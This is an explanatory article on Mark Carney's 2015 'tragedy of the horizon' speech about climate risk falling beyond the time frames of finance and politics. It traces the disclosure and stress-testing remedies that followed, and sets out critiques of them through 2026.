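# Carney's tragedy of the horizon: catastrophic risk beyond decision-makers' time frames

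## The 2015 speech and its argument

The tragedy of the horizon is a problem whose catastrophic effects fall beyond the time frames of those able to prevent it. A horizon here is how far ahead a decision-maker looks because of incentives, tenure or mandate. Mark Carney, then Governor of the Bank of England, gave this name to climate change in a dinner speech at Lloyd's of London, the insurance market, on 29 September 2015. In the speech, *Breaking the Tragedy of the Horizon* (Carney, 2015), he argued that the worst effects of warming will come beyond the period that businesses, politicians and central banks normally consider, and will harm future generations.

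### The speaker and the audience

Carney held two posts in 2015, one of them as governor of the Bank of England. The Bank sets the UK's main interest rate to keep inflation at or near the government's 2% target. It also protects financial stability, the ability of banks, insurers and markets to keep working through large losses, and regulates banks and insurers through its Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA).

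He also chaired the Financial Stability Board, a body in Basel that brings together finance ministries, central banks and regulators, mostly from large economies. It looks for weaknesses in the global financial system and coordinates national authorities' responses. Its charter creates no legal rights or obligations (Financial Stability Board, 2012), so its chair can do little more than convene and persuade.

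The Board had climate change on its agenda because the finance ministers of the G20, the group of major economies, had asked it in April 2015 to convene public and private participants and review how finance could take account of climate-related issues. The request is the last line of an annex to the G20's *Communiqué* (2015). Carney hosted the meeting that followed in the week before he spoke at Lloyd's. Representatives of 196 countries were due to meet in Paris ten weeks after the speech to negotiate a climate agreement, and he was careful to say that the choice of climate policy belonged to them and not to central bankers.

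Insurers were a sensible first audience because they had long paid for storm damage. On the day of the speech, the Prudential Regulation Authority published *The impact of climate change on the UK insurance sector* (2015), a study that the UK's environment department had invited it to write. In it, the regulator called insurance a natural starting point for the Bank because supervising insurers already requires a fairly long horizon. A life insurance policy can run for decades, and a liability claim can arise decades after the event that caused it. Even so, *Carney sees ‘clear interest’ in preparing for transition to lower-carbon economy*, an article in the trade publication Central Banking, described the speech as a rare example of a central banker addressing climate change directly.

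### Why waiting fails

Carney told the insurers that they were among the most determined advocates of early action, then asked why so little was happening elsewhere. He answered that the catastrophic effects of climate change would come "beyond the traditional horizons of most actors". They would fall outside the business cycle, the political cycle, and the period that technocratic authorities such as central banks can consider under their mandates.

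Carney gave figures only for the financial horizons. The horizon for monetary policy, the setting of interest rates, is 2 to 3 years. For financial stability policy, it is about a decade, the outer edge of the credit cycle (the swing between easy and tight lending). Credit ratings, the grades that agencies give to borrowers, typically cover the next 3 to 5 years.

Carney's support for these claims is uneven. He could speak with authority about central banks because he ran one. His evidence about business was a set of surveys in which few executives listed climate change as a pressing near-term risk. That is weak evidence of a short horizon, because an executive who thinks in decades might well give the same answer. He cited no evidence about politicians, presumably because he expected his audience to agree.

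A short horizon does harm because people cannot wait for the danger from warming to come into view and then deal with it. Warming depends on cumulative emissions, and much of the carbon dioxide that people emit stays in the atmosphere for more than a century, so the total matters more than the amount in any one year. A carbon budget is the total that the world can still emit while keeping warming under some limit. The Prudential Regulation Authority took its figure from the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN's climate science body, which put the budget at about 1,000 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide from 2011 onwards for a better than 66% chance of staying within 2 degrees. At the emission rates of the time, the world would use up this budget within 25 years.

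Rough arithmetic shows the effect of delay. A carbon budget of 1,000 billion tonnes used up evenly over 25 years means emissions of 40 billion tonnes a year. If emissions start falling immediately, in a straight line to zero, the budget allows 50 years for the decline. Waiting ten years uses 400 billion tonnes, and the remaining 600 billion allows 30 years. After twenty years of waiting, only 10 years remain to reach zero, and emissions must fall by 4 billion tonnes each year instead of 0.8 billion. This calculation ignores any technology for removing carbon dioxide from the air, but it correctly shows that delay makes the required cuts steeper, which is what Carney meant when he said that earlier action makes for a less costly adjustment.

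An authority with a ten-year horizon first notices a catastrophe when it is ten years away, and by then most of the emissions that will cause it are already in the atmosphere. So once climate change becomes a defining issue for financial stability, Carney said, "it may already be too late". He did not say at Lloyd's what it might be too late to do. A year later, in *Resolving the climate paradox*, Carney (2016) specified that he meant stabilising the climate at 2 degrees. This is a narrower claim than saying it may be too late to do any good, and it is more defensible because each further tonne of emissions still adds to the warming.

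### The horizon and the commons

The phrase plays on the tragedy of the commons, in which many users overuse a shared resource. Suppose ten herders share a pasture, and one more cow earns its owner $10 but does $30 worth of damage to the grass, or $3 to each herder. The owner gains $7 by adding the cow, while the group loses $20, and every other herder has the same incentive. But everyone who loses is present, so the herders can bargain to divide the pasture or cap the size of the herd. This is roughly what Carney meant when he said that the solution to the commons lies in property rights and supply management.

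Nobody can bargain with people who do not exist yet. The present generation imposes a cost on later ones that it has, in Carney's words, "no direct incentive to fix". Economists call this kind of cost an externality: it falls on people other than those who cause it, and the price they pay leaves it out. The herders' cows cause an externality too. What Carney added was that the other people live later. (Climate change is a commons problem as well, of course. Nearly 200 countries share one atmosphere, and each would prefer the others to do the cutting. The contrast makes a good line, but the two descriptions are compatible.)

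Carney's definition of the tragedy combines two claims in one sentence: decision-makers don't look far enough ahead, and the harm falls on future people whom no present actor has an incentive to protect. Either can be true without the other. A bank regulator with a ten-year horizon may miss a crash in year 12 that ruins the same country, the same banks and quite possibly the same regulator. That horizon is too short even though no future generation is involved. Conversely, a family firm may plan carefully for the family a century ahead. Its owners may know that their emissions will flood other people's grandchildren and still have no financial reason to stop.

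The distinction affects which remedy would work. A longer horizon would help the regulator but not the family firm, which would need a carbon price or a law. Carney never separated the two claims. In *A New Horizon*, Carney (2019) repeated the definition, narrowing "most actors" to most banks, investors and financial policymakers but keeping both halves.

### A cut-off is not a discount rate

Economists usually handle distant costs with a discount rate, the yearly rate at which future costs and benefits get less weight than present ones. A horizon is instead a cut-off, and costs and benefits past it get no weight at all.

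Suppose that spending 100 now avoids a loss of 1,000 in year 40. Discounted at 3% a year, which means dividing by 1.03 forty times, the loss is equivalent to about 307 today, so the spending is worthwhile. At 7%, it is equivalent to about 67, so the spending is not worthwhile. The break-even rate is just under 6%. A decision-maker who ignores everything after year 10 would count no benefit from the spending at either rate.

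With a loss a hundred times as large, the difference becomes starker:

| How the decision-maker treats the future | Value today of a loss of 1,000 in year 40 | Value today of a loss of 100,000 in year 40 |
|---|---|---|
| Discounts at 3% a year | about 307 | about 30,700 |
| Discounts at 7% a year | about 67 | about 6,700 |
| Stops counting at year 10 | 0 | 0 |

The person discounting at 7%, who turned down the first deal, would readily accept the second. The size of the loss makes no difference to the person with the cut-off, so a cut-off is a bad way to judge catastrophic risks.

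Carney's diagnosis is about cut-offs, the number of years that each cycle or mandate covers. He made no argument about the right discount rate, so someone could accept everything he said about horizons and still favour a high one. Lowering a central bank's discount rate from 7% to 3% might also change nothing it does if its mandate ends at year 10. Real institutions probably both discount the future and stop considering it after a certain point, so when they neglect a distant risk, it is hard to tell from the outside which practice is responsible.

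### Three ways climate change reaches finance

So far the argument gives a central banker reason to worry but no obvious reason to act, because the catastrophe lies outside the mandate. The rest of Carney's diagnosis identified three channels through which losses could reach banks, insurers and investors sooner.

Physical risk is financial loss from climate and weather events such as floods and storms. Inflation-adjusted insured losses from weather events rose from about $10bn a year in the 1980s to about $50bn a year over the decade before the speech. Using the same data, the Prudential Regulation Authority noted that research generally attributes the rise mainly to growth in the amount of insured property exposed to damage, with signs that climate change is adding to it. Losses have kept rising since the speech. In *Climate change presses on* (2026), its annual count of disaster losses,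 the reinsurer Munich Re reports an inflation-adjusted average of $107bn for the past ten years, although this figure includes earthquakes. Losses still vary widely over shorter periods. Willard (2026), in *Gallagher Re estimates global insured cat losses at $92bn for 9M'26*, reported the lowest nine-month figure since 2019.

Superstorm Sandy, which struck New York in 2012, is a clearer example because researchers tried to isolate the effect of sea-level rise. The water at the southern tip of Manhattan had risen about 20 centimetres since the 1950s. Carney said that this rise, with everything else held constant, had increased insured losses from Sandy by 30% in New York alone. Lloyd's, which produced the research, applies the 30% only to ground-up surge losses, meaning damage from the storm surge before deductibles and policy limits, and not to wind damage.

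General insurers, which cover property, were coping well with climate risk in 2015 because they mostly sell cover one year at a time and can raise the price or leave the following year. European rules were about to require them to hold enough capital to survive a 1-in-200-year loss, but that test covers losses over a single year. This short horizon protects insurers but not homeowners with decades left on a mortgage. Carney described extreme cases in the Caribbean, which he said were rare, where owners could no longer buy private cover. Mortgage lending dried up, property values collapsed, and people abandoned whole neighbourhoods.

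Liability risk is financial loss from compensation claims by those harmed by climate change. Carney cited asbestos as a precedent. AM Best, a ratings agency for insurers, expected it to cost the industry $85bn in the United States. Insurers kept covering asbestos until 1985, well after its dangers were common knowledge, and the cancer it causes can take decades to appear, so claims fell on policies that underwriters had priced long before. Carney equated the expected cost to almost three times the losses from Hurricane Sandy, but it was more than three times the PRA's own estimate of $20bn to $25bn for Sandy.

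He was right to warn against leaning too hard on the comparison, because courts had so far dismissed most climate claims. The residents of Kivalina, an Alaskan village losing its land to flooding, sued the energy industry for damages, but a court dismissed the case because they lacked standing. In June 2015 a judge in The Hague did order the Dutch government to cut emissions by 25% from 1990 levels by 2020, but the order did not require a payout that an insurer would have to fund. The PRA itself acknowledged that one could call this channel "quite speculative".

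The remaining channel, transition risk, is the risk of financial loss from the repricing of assets as the economy moves away from fossil fuels. Carney said that the carbon budget, the amount the world could burn and still probably stay within 2 degrees, was between one fifth and one third of proven reserves of oil, gas and coal. The rest would be "stranded", meaning that it could not be burned without expensive carbon capture technology. Companies in the extraction sectors made up 19% of the FTSE 100, the index of the largest firms on the London stock market, and heavy energy users and utilities another 11% by value. Worldwide, the two groups accounted for about a third of shares and bonds.

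Carney called the exposure of UK investors, including insurers, "potentially huge". But his own regulator, the PRA, estimated that energy companies accounted for only about 5% of life insurers' assets and 2.2% of other insurers' assets, and much of that was in utilities rather than fossil fuel producers. The true exposure was higher, because the estimates counted only large holdings and left out energy-intensive industries. Even so, the insurers in his audience were probably less vulnerable to stranded reserves than the index figures suggest.

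### The danger of sudden repricing

Transition risk matters more to the argument than the other two channels because it can arrive at any time. A government can pass a law next year, or a cheap battery can reach the market. Prices also move before the change itself happens. Carney pointed out in 2016 that about 90% of the value of a typical German utility bond came from payments more than five years away. The price of such a bond can fall immediately if investors revise their expectations for the 2040s. (The figure also suggests that bond investors, at least, look some way past the business cycle.) A market panic about the catastrophe may therefore happen well within a central bank's horizon, even though the catastrophe itself is beyond it.

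Carney thought the price of fossil fuel assets should fall if it was too high because it left out an externality, but he worried about it falling too quickly. When many investors take the same losses at once, some have to sell, which pushes prices down further, and lenders who have lost capital lend less to everyone, including firms outside coal and oil. He called this a climate "Minsky moment", after the economist Hyman Minsky, who described how long calm periods encourage risky borrowing that then collapses suddenly. In a small early example, the four largest US coal producers lost more than 99% of their combined market value between the end of 2010 and September 2016, and three filed for bankruptcy. Climate policy was only one cause, and Carney's chart of coal shares plotted the price of natural gas, a competing fuel, alongside the new regulations.

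Carney therefore warned at Lloyd's that "an abrupt resolution of the tragedy of horizons" would threaten financial stability. He said the safest course was a transition that starts early and follows a predictable path, and he proposed company disclosure and stress tests to help markets anticipate it. Delay adds to the physical damage. It also shrinks the carbon budget, so any government still determined to meet the 2-degree limit has to force the transition through faster. Waiting twenty years and then trying to complete the transition in ten would cause the kind of repricing that Carney feared.

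## Disclosure and stress tests as the remedy

Carney wanted to address the tragedy of the horizon by giving investors enough information about distant losses for prices to reflect them now. At Lloyd's, he proposed consistent disclosure by companies, guidance from governments on the future price of carbon, and stress tests of financial firms. He wanted the financial system to be ready for whatever climate policy governments chose, and none of these measures forces anyone to emit less.

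### What Carney proposed

In climate disclosure, companies publish their emissions, their climate risks and their plans for dealing with them. In 2015 Carney counted nearly 400 disclosure initiatives, and over 90% of FTSE 100 firms took part in at least one. But the initiatives differed so much in scope and ambition that investors could not easily compare companies. He suggested that an industry-led group write a single voluntary standard, as banks, analysts and investors had done for bank risk reporting after the financial crisis.

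Carney wanted companies to report what they emit today and how they plan to reach net zero, the point at which they add no more greenhouse gas to the air than they remove. In his 2016 Berlin lecture, he stressed that a current carbon footprint is not enough to assess a company's financial risk. Two steelmakers with the same emissions are very different investments if only one is paying for a cleaner furnace. So he also wanted companies to describe their capital spending and research, and to test their strategies against different climate policies.

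The carbon price guidance would be a corridor, with a minimum and a maximum that rise until the price fully offsets the externality. The corridor would be only indicative, so no one would have to pay it, but an analyst could multiply a company's emissions by a plausible future price and see how much profit was left. Stress tests would apply the same thinking to whole portfolios. Carney called them a possible "time machine" for risks that might otherwise stay hidden for years.

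Some people wanted regulators to speed up green lending by changing how much capital (owners' money that absorbs losses) banks and insurers must hold, although green loans can also default. Carney rejected this more forceful tool as flawed because history showed the danger of using rules designed for financial stability to pursue other goals.

His objection does not rule out extra capital where climate change makes a loan riskier. In *Central banks could use capital buffers to protect against climate risks*, De Meulemeester (2026) reported on an updated guide for central banks that covers this use.

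### A building with a loss in year 40

Suppose the owner of a building will sell it in year 10, and a flood in year 40 will cost whoever owns it then 1,000. A flood wall costing 200 today would prevent the loss. If buyers know nothing about the flood, the present owner gets the same price with or without the wall and has no reason to build it.

Now suppose everyone knows. At a discount rate of 3% a year, a buyer in year 10 will pay 412 less for the unprotected building, because the loss is then 30 years away. That price cut is worth 307 to the owner today, so the wall is a good investment even for an owner who will sell in year 10.

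The buyer doesn't need a 30-year horizon either. Someone who buys in year 10 and plans to sell in year 20 will worry about what the next buyer will pay. A chain of owners with ten-year horizons can therefore cover forty years, as long as each of them foresees the next one's price. This is the strongest argument for Carney's remedy, but it fails if some later buyer won't know about the risk, or if owners expect the government to compensate them. Disclosure also doesn't change the discount rate. At 7%, the price cut is worth only 67 today, so the wall doesn't get built.

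In a second case, the only difference is that the building's heating system does 1,000 worth of climate damage in year 40 to farmers in another country, who own no part of the building and have no claim on its owner. Even if the seller discloses all of this, a buyer who cares only about money will pay the same price as before, because no owner of the building will ever have to pay for the damage. The damage is an externality, so disclosure can't correct it the way it corrected the mispricing in the first case.

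A government can turn the second case into the first by passing a law that makes the owner pay for the damage. If buyers think there is a 50% chance of such a law, the price falls by about 153 today at the 3% rate. That is why Carney wanted the carbon price corridor, and why disclosure would do little to reduce emissions without any prospect of climate policy.

### From a voluntary task force to law

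In December 2015, the Financial Stability Board, which Carney chaired, announced the Task Force on Climate-related Financial Disclosures (TCFD) under Michael Bloomberg, the businessman and former mayor of New York (FSB, 2015). The task force finalised its recommendations in 2017, asking for 11 disclosures on governance, strategy, risk management, and metrics and targets. One covers how a company's strategy would hold up under different climate scenarios, including one with warming of 2 degrees or less, much as Carney had suggested in Berlin.

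Companies took up the easier parts of the task force's recommendations. Its last status report found that 58% of companies met at least five of the 11 recommendations for fiscal year 2022 and only 4% met all of them, according to Accounting Today's *As TCFD winds down, more companies are making climate disclosures*.

That report, in October 2023, was the task force's last, as the FSB (2023) confirmed. The International Sustainability Standards Board (ISSB) took over the monitoring of company disclosures in 2024, as IR Magazine reported. The ISSB is part of the IFRS Foundation, which oversees international accounting standards, and had issued its own climate standard in June 2023. The ISSB cannot require companies to use the standard, so governments have to adopt it or write their own rules.

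The UK requires its largest companies to disclose in line with the TCFD for financial years starting on or after 6 April 2022. The rules cover listed companies, banks and insurers with more than 500 employees, and private companies of that size with turnover above £500m.

The European Union's 2022 reporting directive goes further by requiring companies to report both how climate change affects them and how they affect the climate. Information about their effect on the climate, which is the externality, won't change the price of the building in the example, but it may help governments, customers and campaigners. In December 2025, EU negotiators agreed to limit the directive to companies with more than 1,000 employees and turnover above €450m, which removed most of the companies originally in scope.

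The US Securities and Exchange Commission adopted a climate disclosure rule in March 2024, put it on hold the next month after legal challenges, and voted in March 2025 to stop defending it in court. A 2023 California law requires companies that do business in the state and have revenue above $1bn to report their emissions, starting in 2026. A large company's duty to disclose therefore still depends heavily on where it operates, although Carney asked for consistent disclosure.

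### The Bank of England's stress test

Central banks developed scenarios for climate stress tests through the Network for Greening the Financial System (NGFS), which a group of them launched in December 2017. The network had 147 member central banks and supervisors by December 2025, even after several US agencies left. The Bank of England based its own exercise on the second phase of the network's scenarios, as it explains in *Climate-scenario analysis and stress testing*.

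The Bank of England's *Results of the 2021 Climate Biennial Exploratory Scenario (CBES)* (2022) cover the largest UK banks and insurers. The seven lenders among them made about 70% of UK bank lending to households and businesses. Each firm estimated its losses over 30 years in three scenarios:

| Scenario | Climate policy | Carbon price per tonne, UK and EU | Warming at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
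| Early Action | Tightens gradually from the start | From about $30 to just under $900 by 2050 | 1.8°C |
| Late Action | Starts a decade later, then tightens suddenly | $30 until 2030, then up to more than $1,000 by 2050 | 1.8°C |
| No Additional Action | No new policy | None added | 3.3°C |

The Bank of England's climate stress test covers 30 years, which is ten times the horizon for monetary policy but still too short to include the worst damage. Its No Additional Action scenario therefore takes climate outcomes that would occur only later in the century and places them within the 30 years. Firms then estimate how those outcomes would affect the balance sheets they had at the end of 2020.

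The Late Action scenario more than doubled banks' loss rates, adding about £110bn of losses over the period. Around 40% of these losses came in the first five years of the transition, when carbon prices jump, the UK goes into recession and unemployment reaches 8.5%. Climate-related credit losses were 30% higher than under Early Action, which supports Carney's claim that an early start is safer. Across firms and scenarios, costs averaged roughly 10-15% of annual profits. The Bank judged that firms could bear the costs of the transition without much damage to their capital.

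The results for No Additional Action are more awkward for Carney's argument. Banks projected loss rates just over 50% above normal, well short of the doubling under Late Action. A bank that cared only about its own loan losses over 30 years would therefore rather see governments do nothing than act late. The Bank of England warned that banks were poor at assessing physical damage, and that costs keep building after the scenario ends. Both points are fair, and the second means that even a 30-year test with the damage brought forward misses costs beyond its horizon.

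For insurers, by contrast, No Additional Action was the worst scenario. UK general insurers projected that average annual losses would rise by about 50% by its end, and Bank of England staff thought the increase could be up to four times higher than firms had estimated. But insurers would pass much of the cost on to customers, and around 7% of the households they covered could be left without insurance. A test that measures losses to financial firms will tend to understate harm that those firms can pass on to others.

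All these figures are rough. When several firms assessed the same corporate customer, the most cautious loss estimates averaged about ten times the least cautious. The Bank did not use the results to set capital requirements, and it repeated Carney's view that capital rules are the wrong tool for cutting emissions. It left open the possibility of changing those rules to make firms more resilient.

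### Short scenarios and a retracted estimate

In May 2025, the NGFS published its first short-term scenarios, which run for about five years. In one of them, governments delay climate policy and then impose it abruptly. The network called the new tool "particularly well-suited for climate stress-testing exercises", ESG Dive (2025) reported. Banks plan over periods of about five years, and a sudden repricing could happen within that time. However, the scenarios mostly leave out the distant catastrophe that prompted the exercise.

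The network's long-term scenarios had a different problem. They rely on a damage function, a formula that converts changes in the climate into lost economic output. For the fifth phase of its scenarios, the NGFS (2024) adopted a new function from *The economic commitment of climate change* (Kotz, Levermann and Wenz, 2024), a study in *Nature* by researchers at the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research (PIK). According to the think tank Carbon Tracker's *New NGFS scenarios represent progress on climate risk implications for financial institutions*, the new losses were 15% of world output by 2050, three times the network's earlier estimates.

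In August 2025, Nature published two critiques of the study. One traced much of the result to Uzbekistan. PIK's *Questions and answers about Nature study on economic damages* (2025) explains that the study's data for 1995 to 1999 used the wrong exchange rate, so the Uzbek economy appeared to jump when a different data source took over in 2000. The study had projected a 62% fall in world output by 2100, about three times similar earlier estimates. The critics found that its results were close to those earlier estimates when Uzbekistan was left out.

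The other critique, by Christof Schötz, was that the study understated its uncertainty. Neighbouring regions tend to boom and slump together, so they provide less independent evidence than the authors had assumed. The authors corrected the data and revised their method. Their central estimate of the income loss by mid-century fell only from 19% to 17%, but the likely range widened from 11-29% to 6-31%. Schötz told Retraction Watch (2025) that this did not resolve the issue, because the revised method still left out correlations between distant regions with closely linked economies.

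Nature decided that the changes were too large for a correction. The authors retracted the study on 3 December 2025 and planned to submit a new version for peer review, according to PIK's *Authors retract Nature study on economic damages from climate change* (2025). The same day, the NGFS (2025) told users to bear the retraction in mind. Its short-term scenarios do not rely on the study, and neither do most of the long-term results that concern only transition risk. The Bank of England's exercise predates the study. The NGFS promised a new method in its next long-term scenarios, due at the end of 2026. Those scenarios were not listed on its publications page as of 23 October 2026.

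EDHEC Climate Institute's *Climate economics isn't broken* correctly argued that a dispute over the right damage figure does not negate the threat, but the dispute does weaken the stress tests. In the building example, everyone knew the loss would be 1,000. Investors who read that climate change may cost between 6% and 31% of income can reasonably disagree about today's prices, and more disclosure by companies won't settle that disagreement.

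### What disclosure has changed

Evidence from property markets fits the building example fairly well. *The effect of information about climate risk on property values* (Hino and Burke, 2021) compares US house prices before and after new official maps placed homes in a flood zone. Prices fell by much less than the expected cost of flooding, and the paper estimates that homes in flood zones were overvalued by about $44bn. The discount was larger for commercial buyers and in states that require sellers to disclose flood risk, so information seems to reduce the overpricing without eliminating it.

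*Showing off cleaner hands* (Mésonnier and Nguyen, 2021) studies a French law that, from January 2016, required insurers, pension funds and asset managers, but not banks, to report on their climate exposure. It compares these investors with French banks and with financial institutions elsewhere in the euro area. The investors who had to report cut their holdings of fossil fuel companies' securities by some 40% relative to the others. This is a big effect on portfolios but weaker evidence of an effect on the climate, since somebody else may have bought the shares and bonds, and an oil company can keep drilling under new shareholders.

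*The impact of carbon disclosure mandates on emissions and financial operating performance* (Downar and colleagues, 2021) looked directly at emissions after the UK required listed companies to report their greenhouse gases from 2013. Affected companies cut emissions by about 8% relative to comparable European firms, with no significant change in their gross margins. The building example would predict a smaller cut, because most of the harm from those emissions falls on outsiders. Pressure from customers, campaigners and investors who care about more than returns is a plausible explanation for the difference. However, the study measured emissions at plants in the EU's carbon market, which caps the total. When one company emits less under a cap, it frees permits that another can use, so total emissions may have fallen by less than these companies' cuts.

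### Is transparency enough?

In *Climate Change and Financial Instability* (2017), the geographer Brett Christophers criticised the disclosure agenda as market-led governance, in which the authorities supply information and trust investors to price the risk in an orderly way. Bank regulators had also relied partly on market discipline before 2008, with poor results.

Ameli and colleagues (2020) argued in *Climate finance and disclosure for institutional investors* that the TCFD approach rests on the efficient market hypothesis, the idea that prices fully reflect available information, and that neither theory nor their survey of institutional investors supports it. Pension funds look like natural long-term investors because their liabilities stretch over decades, but in practice habits and incentives keep them from investing that way. Ameli and colleagues accept that transparency can reduce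 some biases and improve prices, but they deny that it can redirect investment on the scale required.

Carney partly answered this objection in 2015, when he said that a market in the transition could bring adjustment forward only if information was available and, "crucially", if government policy and new technology were credible. On this view, disclosure was meant to support climate policy, not replace it. It also helps governments because they cannot easily tax or cap emissions that nobody has measured. The Bank of England's exercise offers some support for this point, since firms repeatedly said their estimates were weak because they lacked data on their customers' emissions and plans.

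This answers the charge that Carney thought information alone would be enough. It doesn't fully answer Ameli and colleagues, whose evidence suggests that investors may fail to act on risks even when the information is good and the losses would be their own. The house price evidence also suggests this. Carney sometimes promised more than his own condition allows. He closed the Lloyd's speech by saying that "by managing what gets measured" we can break the tragedy of the horizon, without mentioning a carbon price.

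## Objections and political retreat, 2020 to 2026

Some critics dispute Carney's assumption that banks and insurers face climate losses they have not yet noticed. They think there is little to notice, because a lender or a bank regulator has good reasons to look only a few years ahead.

### What a bank regulator can assess

John Cochrane, an economist at Stanford's Hoover Institution, told a European Central Bank (ECB) conference in October 2020 that banks face no financial danger from a changing climate "at the 1, 5 or even 10 year horizon" (Cochrane 2020, *Challenges for central banks*). He argued that nobody can judge the safety of a bank's assets further ahead than that.

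He accepted the science but based his argument on defining risk, for an investor, as the chance of something unforeseen. "We know exactly where the climate is going" over the next five to ten years, he said, and modellers can already price hurricanes and floods over that period. He argued that weather barely affects rich countries' financial systems and that demand for oil is no harder to forecast than demand for anything else. In his view, the main danger to fossil fuel companies is that regulators will destroy them, which is a danger regulators themselves control.

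The last step is the weakest. The ECB decides which bonds it buys, but parliaments pass carbon taxes and engineers develop cheap batteries, and either could, well within ten years, cause the sudden repricing that Carney feared. Cochrane had already argued that political risk is a standard part of valuing a bond. That is true, but investors may still get the price wrong.

His own list of neglected dangers also weakens his argument. He wanted central banks to rehearse for a far deadlier pandemic than Covid, a Chinese invasion of Taiwan and a failure of the card payment system. He thought each was unlikely, but that at least one such event was almost certain within a century. Nobody can measure the ten-year risk of these events either, so it is hard to see why an abrupt change in climate policy should be left off the list. His complaint that central banks were preoccupied with climate at the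 expense of everything else was fair, though. The Bank of England's stress test, in which costs averaged 10-15% of annual profits, also suggests that he was closer to the truth about the size of the risk than Carney was.

Cochrane's objection about mandates is stronger. He argued that central banks are independent of voters on the condition that they stick to limited tasks, and that elected politicians should choose which industries deserve credit. He was responding to Isabel Schnabel, an ECB board member, who had suggested that the ECB take issuers' climate disclosure into account when deciding which securities to accept as collateral. He asked whether the ECB would also back unpopular ways of cutting emissions, such as nuclear power, and how many degrees of warming its plan would prevent. But he said that if the EU explicitly gave the ECB the job, "all of my objections vanish".

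Cochrane does not dispute that society looks too little ahead, but he denies that bank regulators should correct this on their own authority. Carney mostly agreed, since he left climate policy to governments and rejected using capital rules to favour green lending. Project Syndicate's *Central Banking's Green Mission* (2020) went further and called on central banks to tilt the playing field toward sustainability, the kind of ambition that worried Cochrane. The British government went some way towards Cochrane's solution in March 2021, when it added the transition to net zero to the economic policy that the Bank of England must support as a secondary objective. An explicit mandate settles who has the authority, but central bankers may still be bad at picking green projects.

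### Loans that end before the damage

Stuart Kirk, then head of responsible investment at HSBC's asset management arm, made a blunter argument at a Financial Times conference in May 2022. "Climate change is not a financial risk that we need to worry about," he said, in a talk that also criticised Carney by name, according to Bloomberg News' *HSBC's Head of Responsible Investment Attacks Climate 'Nut Jobs'* (2022). The average HSBC loan lasted six years, and Kirk concluded, "What happens to the planet in year seven is irrelevant to our loan book" (Barrett, *There's a reason why regulators want bankers to start planning*, 2022). The slide behind him described climate risk as "too far in the future to matter for most companies".

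HSBC suspended Kirk and said his remarks did not reflect its views, although its executives had approved the speech months earlier. Trellis' *Kirk's inconvenient truth about ESG investing* quotes him as saying that he did not doubt the science at all, and agrees with him that the financial effects are small over the periods investors usually consider. Unlike Cochrane, Kirk denied that the horizon was too short. He thought six years was the right horizon for a six-year loan, and that people and markets would adapt to whatever came later.

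But many borrowers repay an old loan by taking out a new one. Suppose a power plant earns 10 a year and has 30 years left to run. A bank lends its owner 75 for six years, and the owner pays only the interest, planning to borrow the 75 again at the end. At a discount rate of 8%, the plant's remaining 24 years of earnings will then be worth about 105, so another lender will be happy to lend the 75.

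Now suppose that just before the repayment date, the government passes a law that will close such plants in ten years. The plant's remaining earnings are then worth only about 67. Nobody will lend 75 against them, and if the bank seizes and sells the plant, the bank loses 8. The loss comes in year six, before the plant has lost any income, because investors expect the plant to earn nothing from year 17 onward.

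Kirk's own figures also support this reply. He said that valuations of most companies ignore anything after 20 years, so events up to 14 years after the average six-year HSBC loan ends still affect what a borrower is worth. Distant events can therefore cause a loss on a short loan, but the size of the loss depends on how the bank lends. A borrower who repays in instalments will owe much less by year six, and a cautious bank in the example can lend 50 instead of 75.

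*Climate risk is financial risk*, a reply to Kirk by the climate economist Gernot Wagner, adds that banks cannot easily diversify away a risk that affects the whole planet. A bank with a thousand other loans will hardly notice if one coal plant closes, but a carbon law affects many borrowers at once. Wagner also argues that only policy can make businesses pay for risks that they would otherwise pass on to society. This is the externality half of Carney's definition, which Kirk's argument doesn't address. Kirk asked who cares if Miami is six metres under water in 100 years, but even if HSBC had been repaid by then, the city would still be flooded.

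### Risks that past data miss

*The Green Swan* (Bolton, Despres, Pereira da Silva, Samama and Svartzman, 2020) had already challenged the idea that a risk must be measurable to matter. The Bank for International Settlements, a Basel institution that serves central banks, published the book. The book's title adapts "black swan", the writer Nassim Taleb's term for a rare and extreme event that people can explain only afterwards.

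Banks usually estimate risk from past losses. If 1% of similar borrowers defaulted in each of the last 20 years, a model will predict something near 1% next year. The book argues that this method fails for climate change because the past contains no example of the conditions to come. Warming can cross thresholds, and one failure can set off others. A drought, for example, may ruin a harvest, raise food prices and bring down a government. Green swans also differ from black swans because some combination of these events is nearly certain to happen, though nobody can say when or in what form.

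The book recommends using scenarios instead of extrapolation, but notes that no set of scenarios can cover every chain of events. It warns that central banks might have to act as "climate rescuers of last resort", buying assets that have lost their value, and that this would not stop the warming. It therefore calls for governments to act alongside central banks, through carbon prices and other measures.

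Events have since cast some doubt on Cochrane's confidence about the next decade. In November 2026 the global average temperature was more than 2.05°C above preindustrial levels, which many climate models had not projected to happen for another seven or eight years, ABC News reported in *Carney concedes Canada will miss climate targets, shifts to investment-led plan* (2026). Scientists attributed the spike partly to a strong El Niño, a natural warming of the Pacific, and one hot month does not cause a bank to fail. Still, even someone who claimed in 2020 to know exactly where the climate was going would probably not have predicted the spike.

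*The Green Swan* explains why models fail better than it explains what a regulator should do. A regulator cannot work out how much capital to require against a loss of unknown size. Cochrane suggested that if climate did threaten the financial system, banks should fund themselves with more equity and less short-term debt. The book's argument strengthens the case for this, because extra equity absorbs losses whether or not anyone foresaw their cause.

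### When the damage is no longer distant

If serious climate damage is already happening, distance in time can't fully explain why governments do so little about it. Floods that destroy homes this year fall within every horizon Carney listed. On his account, action should strengthen as the damage gets closer, but much of it weakened in 2025 and 2026.

The rise in disaster losses must be used carefully as evidence here. Roger Pielke Jr., a political scientist who studies disasters, defended Kirk in The Blindspot's *Altif transcripts the Stuart Kirk affair* and attributed rising disaster costs overwhelmingly to population growth. The Prudential Regulation Authority had broadly agreed, although it saw signs of a climate contribution. The objection requires only that warming cause enough of the rise for voters and ministers to notice.

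A good reply to the objection is that most of the benefit of cutting emissions still lies beyond the political horizon, even though the harm now falls within it. Today's damage comes from past emissions, and cutting emissions today mostly reduces damage decades from now. A minister who sees a flood and wants to prevent the next one will get quicker results from a flood wall than from a carbon tax.

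Even so, other explanations for inaction don't depend on short horizons. One is free riding, in which each country prefers the others to pay. Suppose a country spends 100 on cutting emissions, which prevents 1,000 of damage worldwide, and the country would have suffered 2% of that damage. It gets back only 20, so it would lose money even if it looked a thousand years ahead and used a discount rate of zero.

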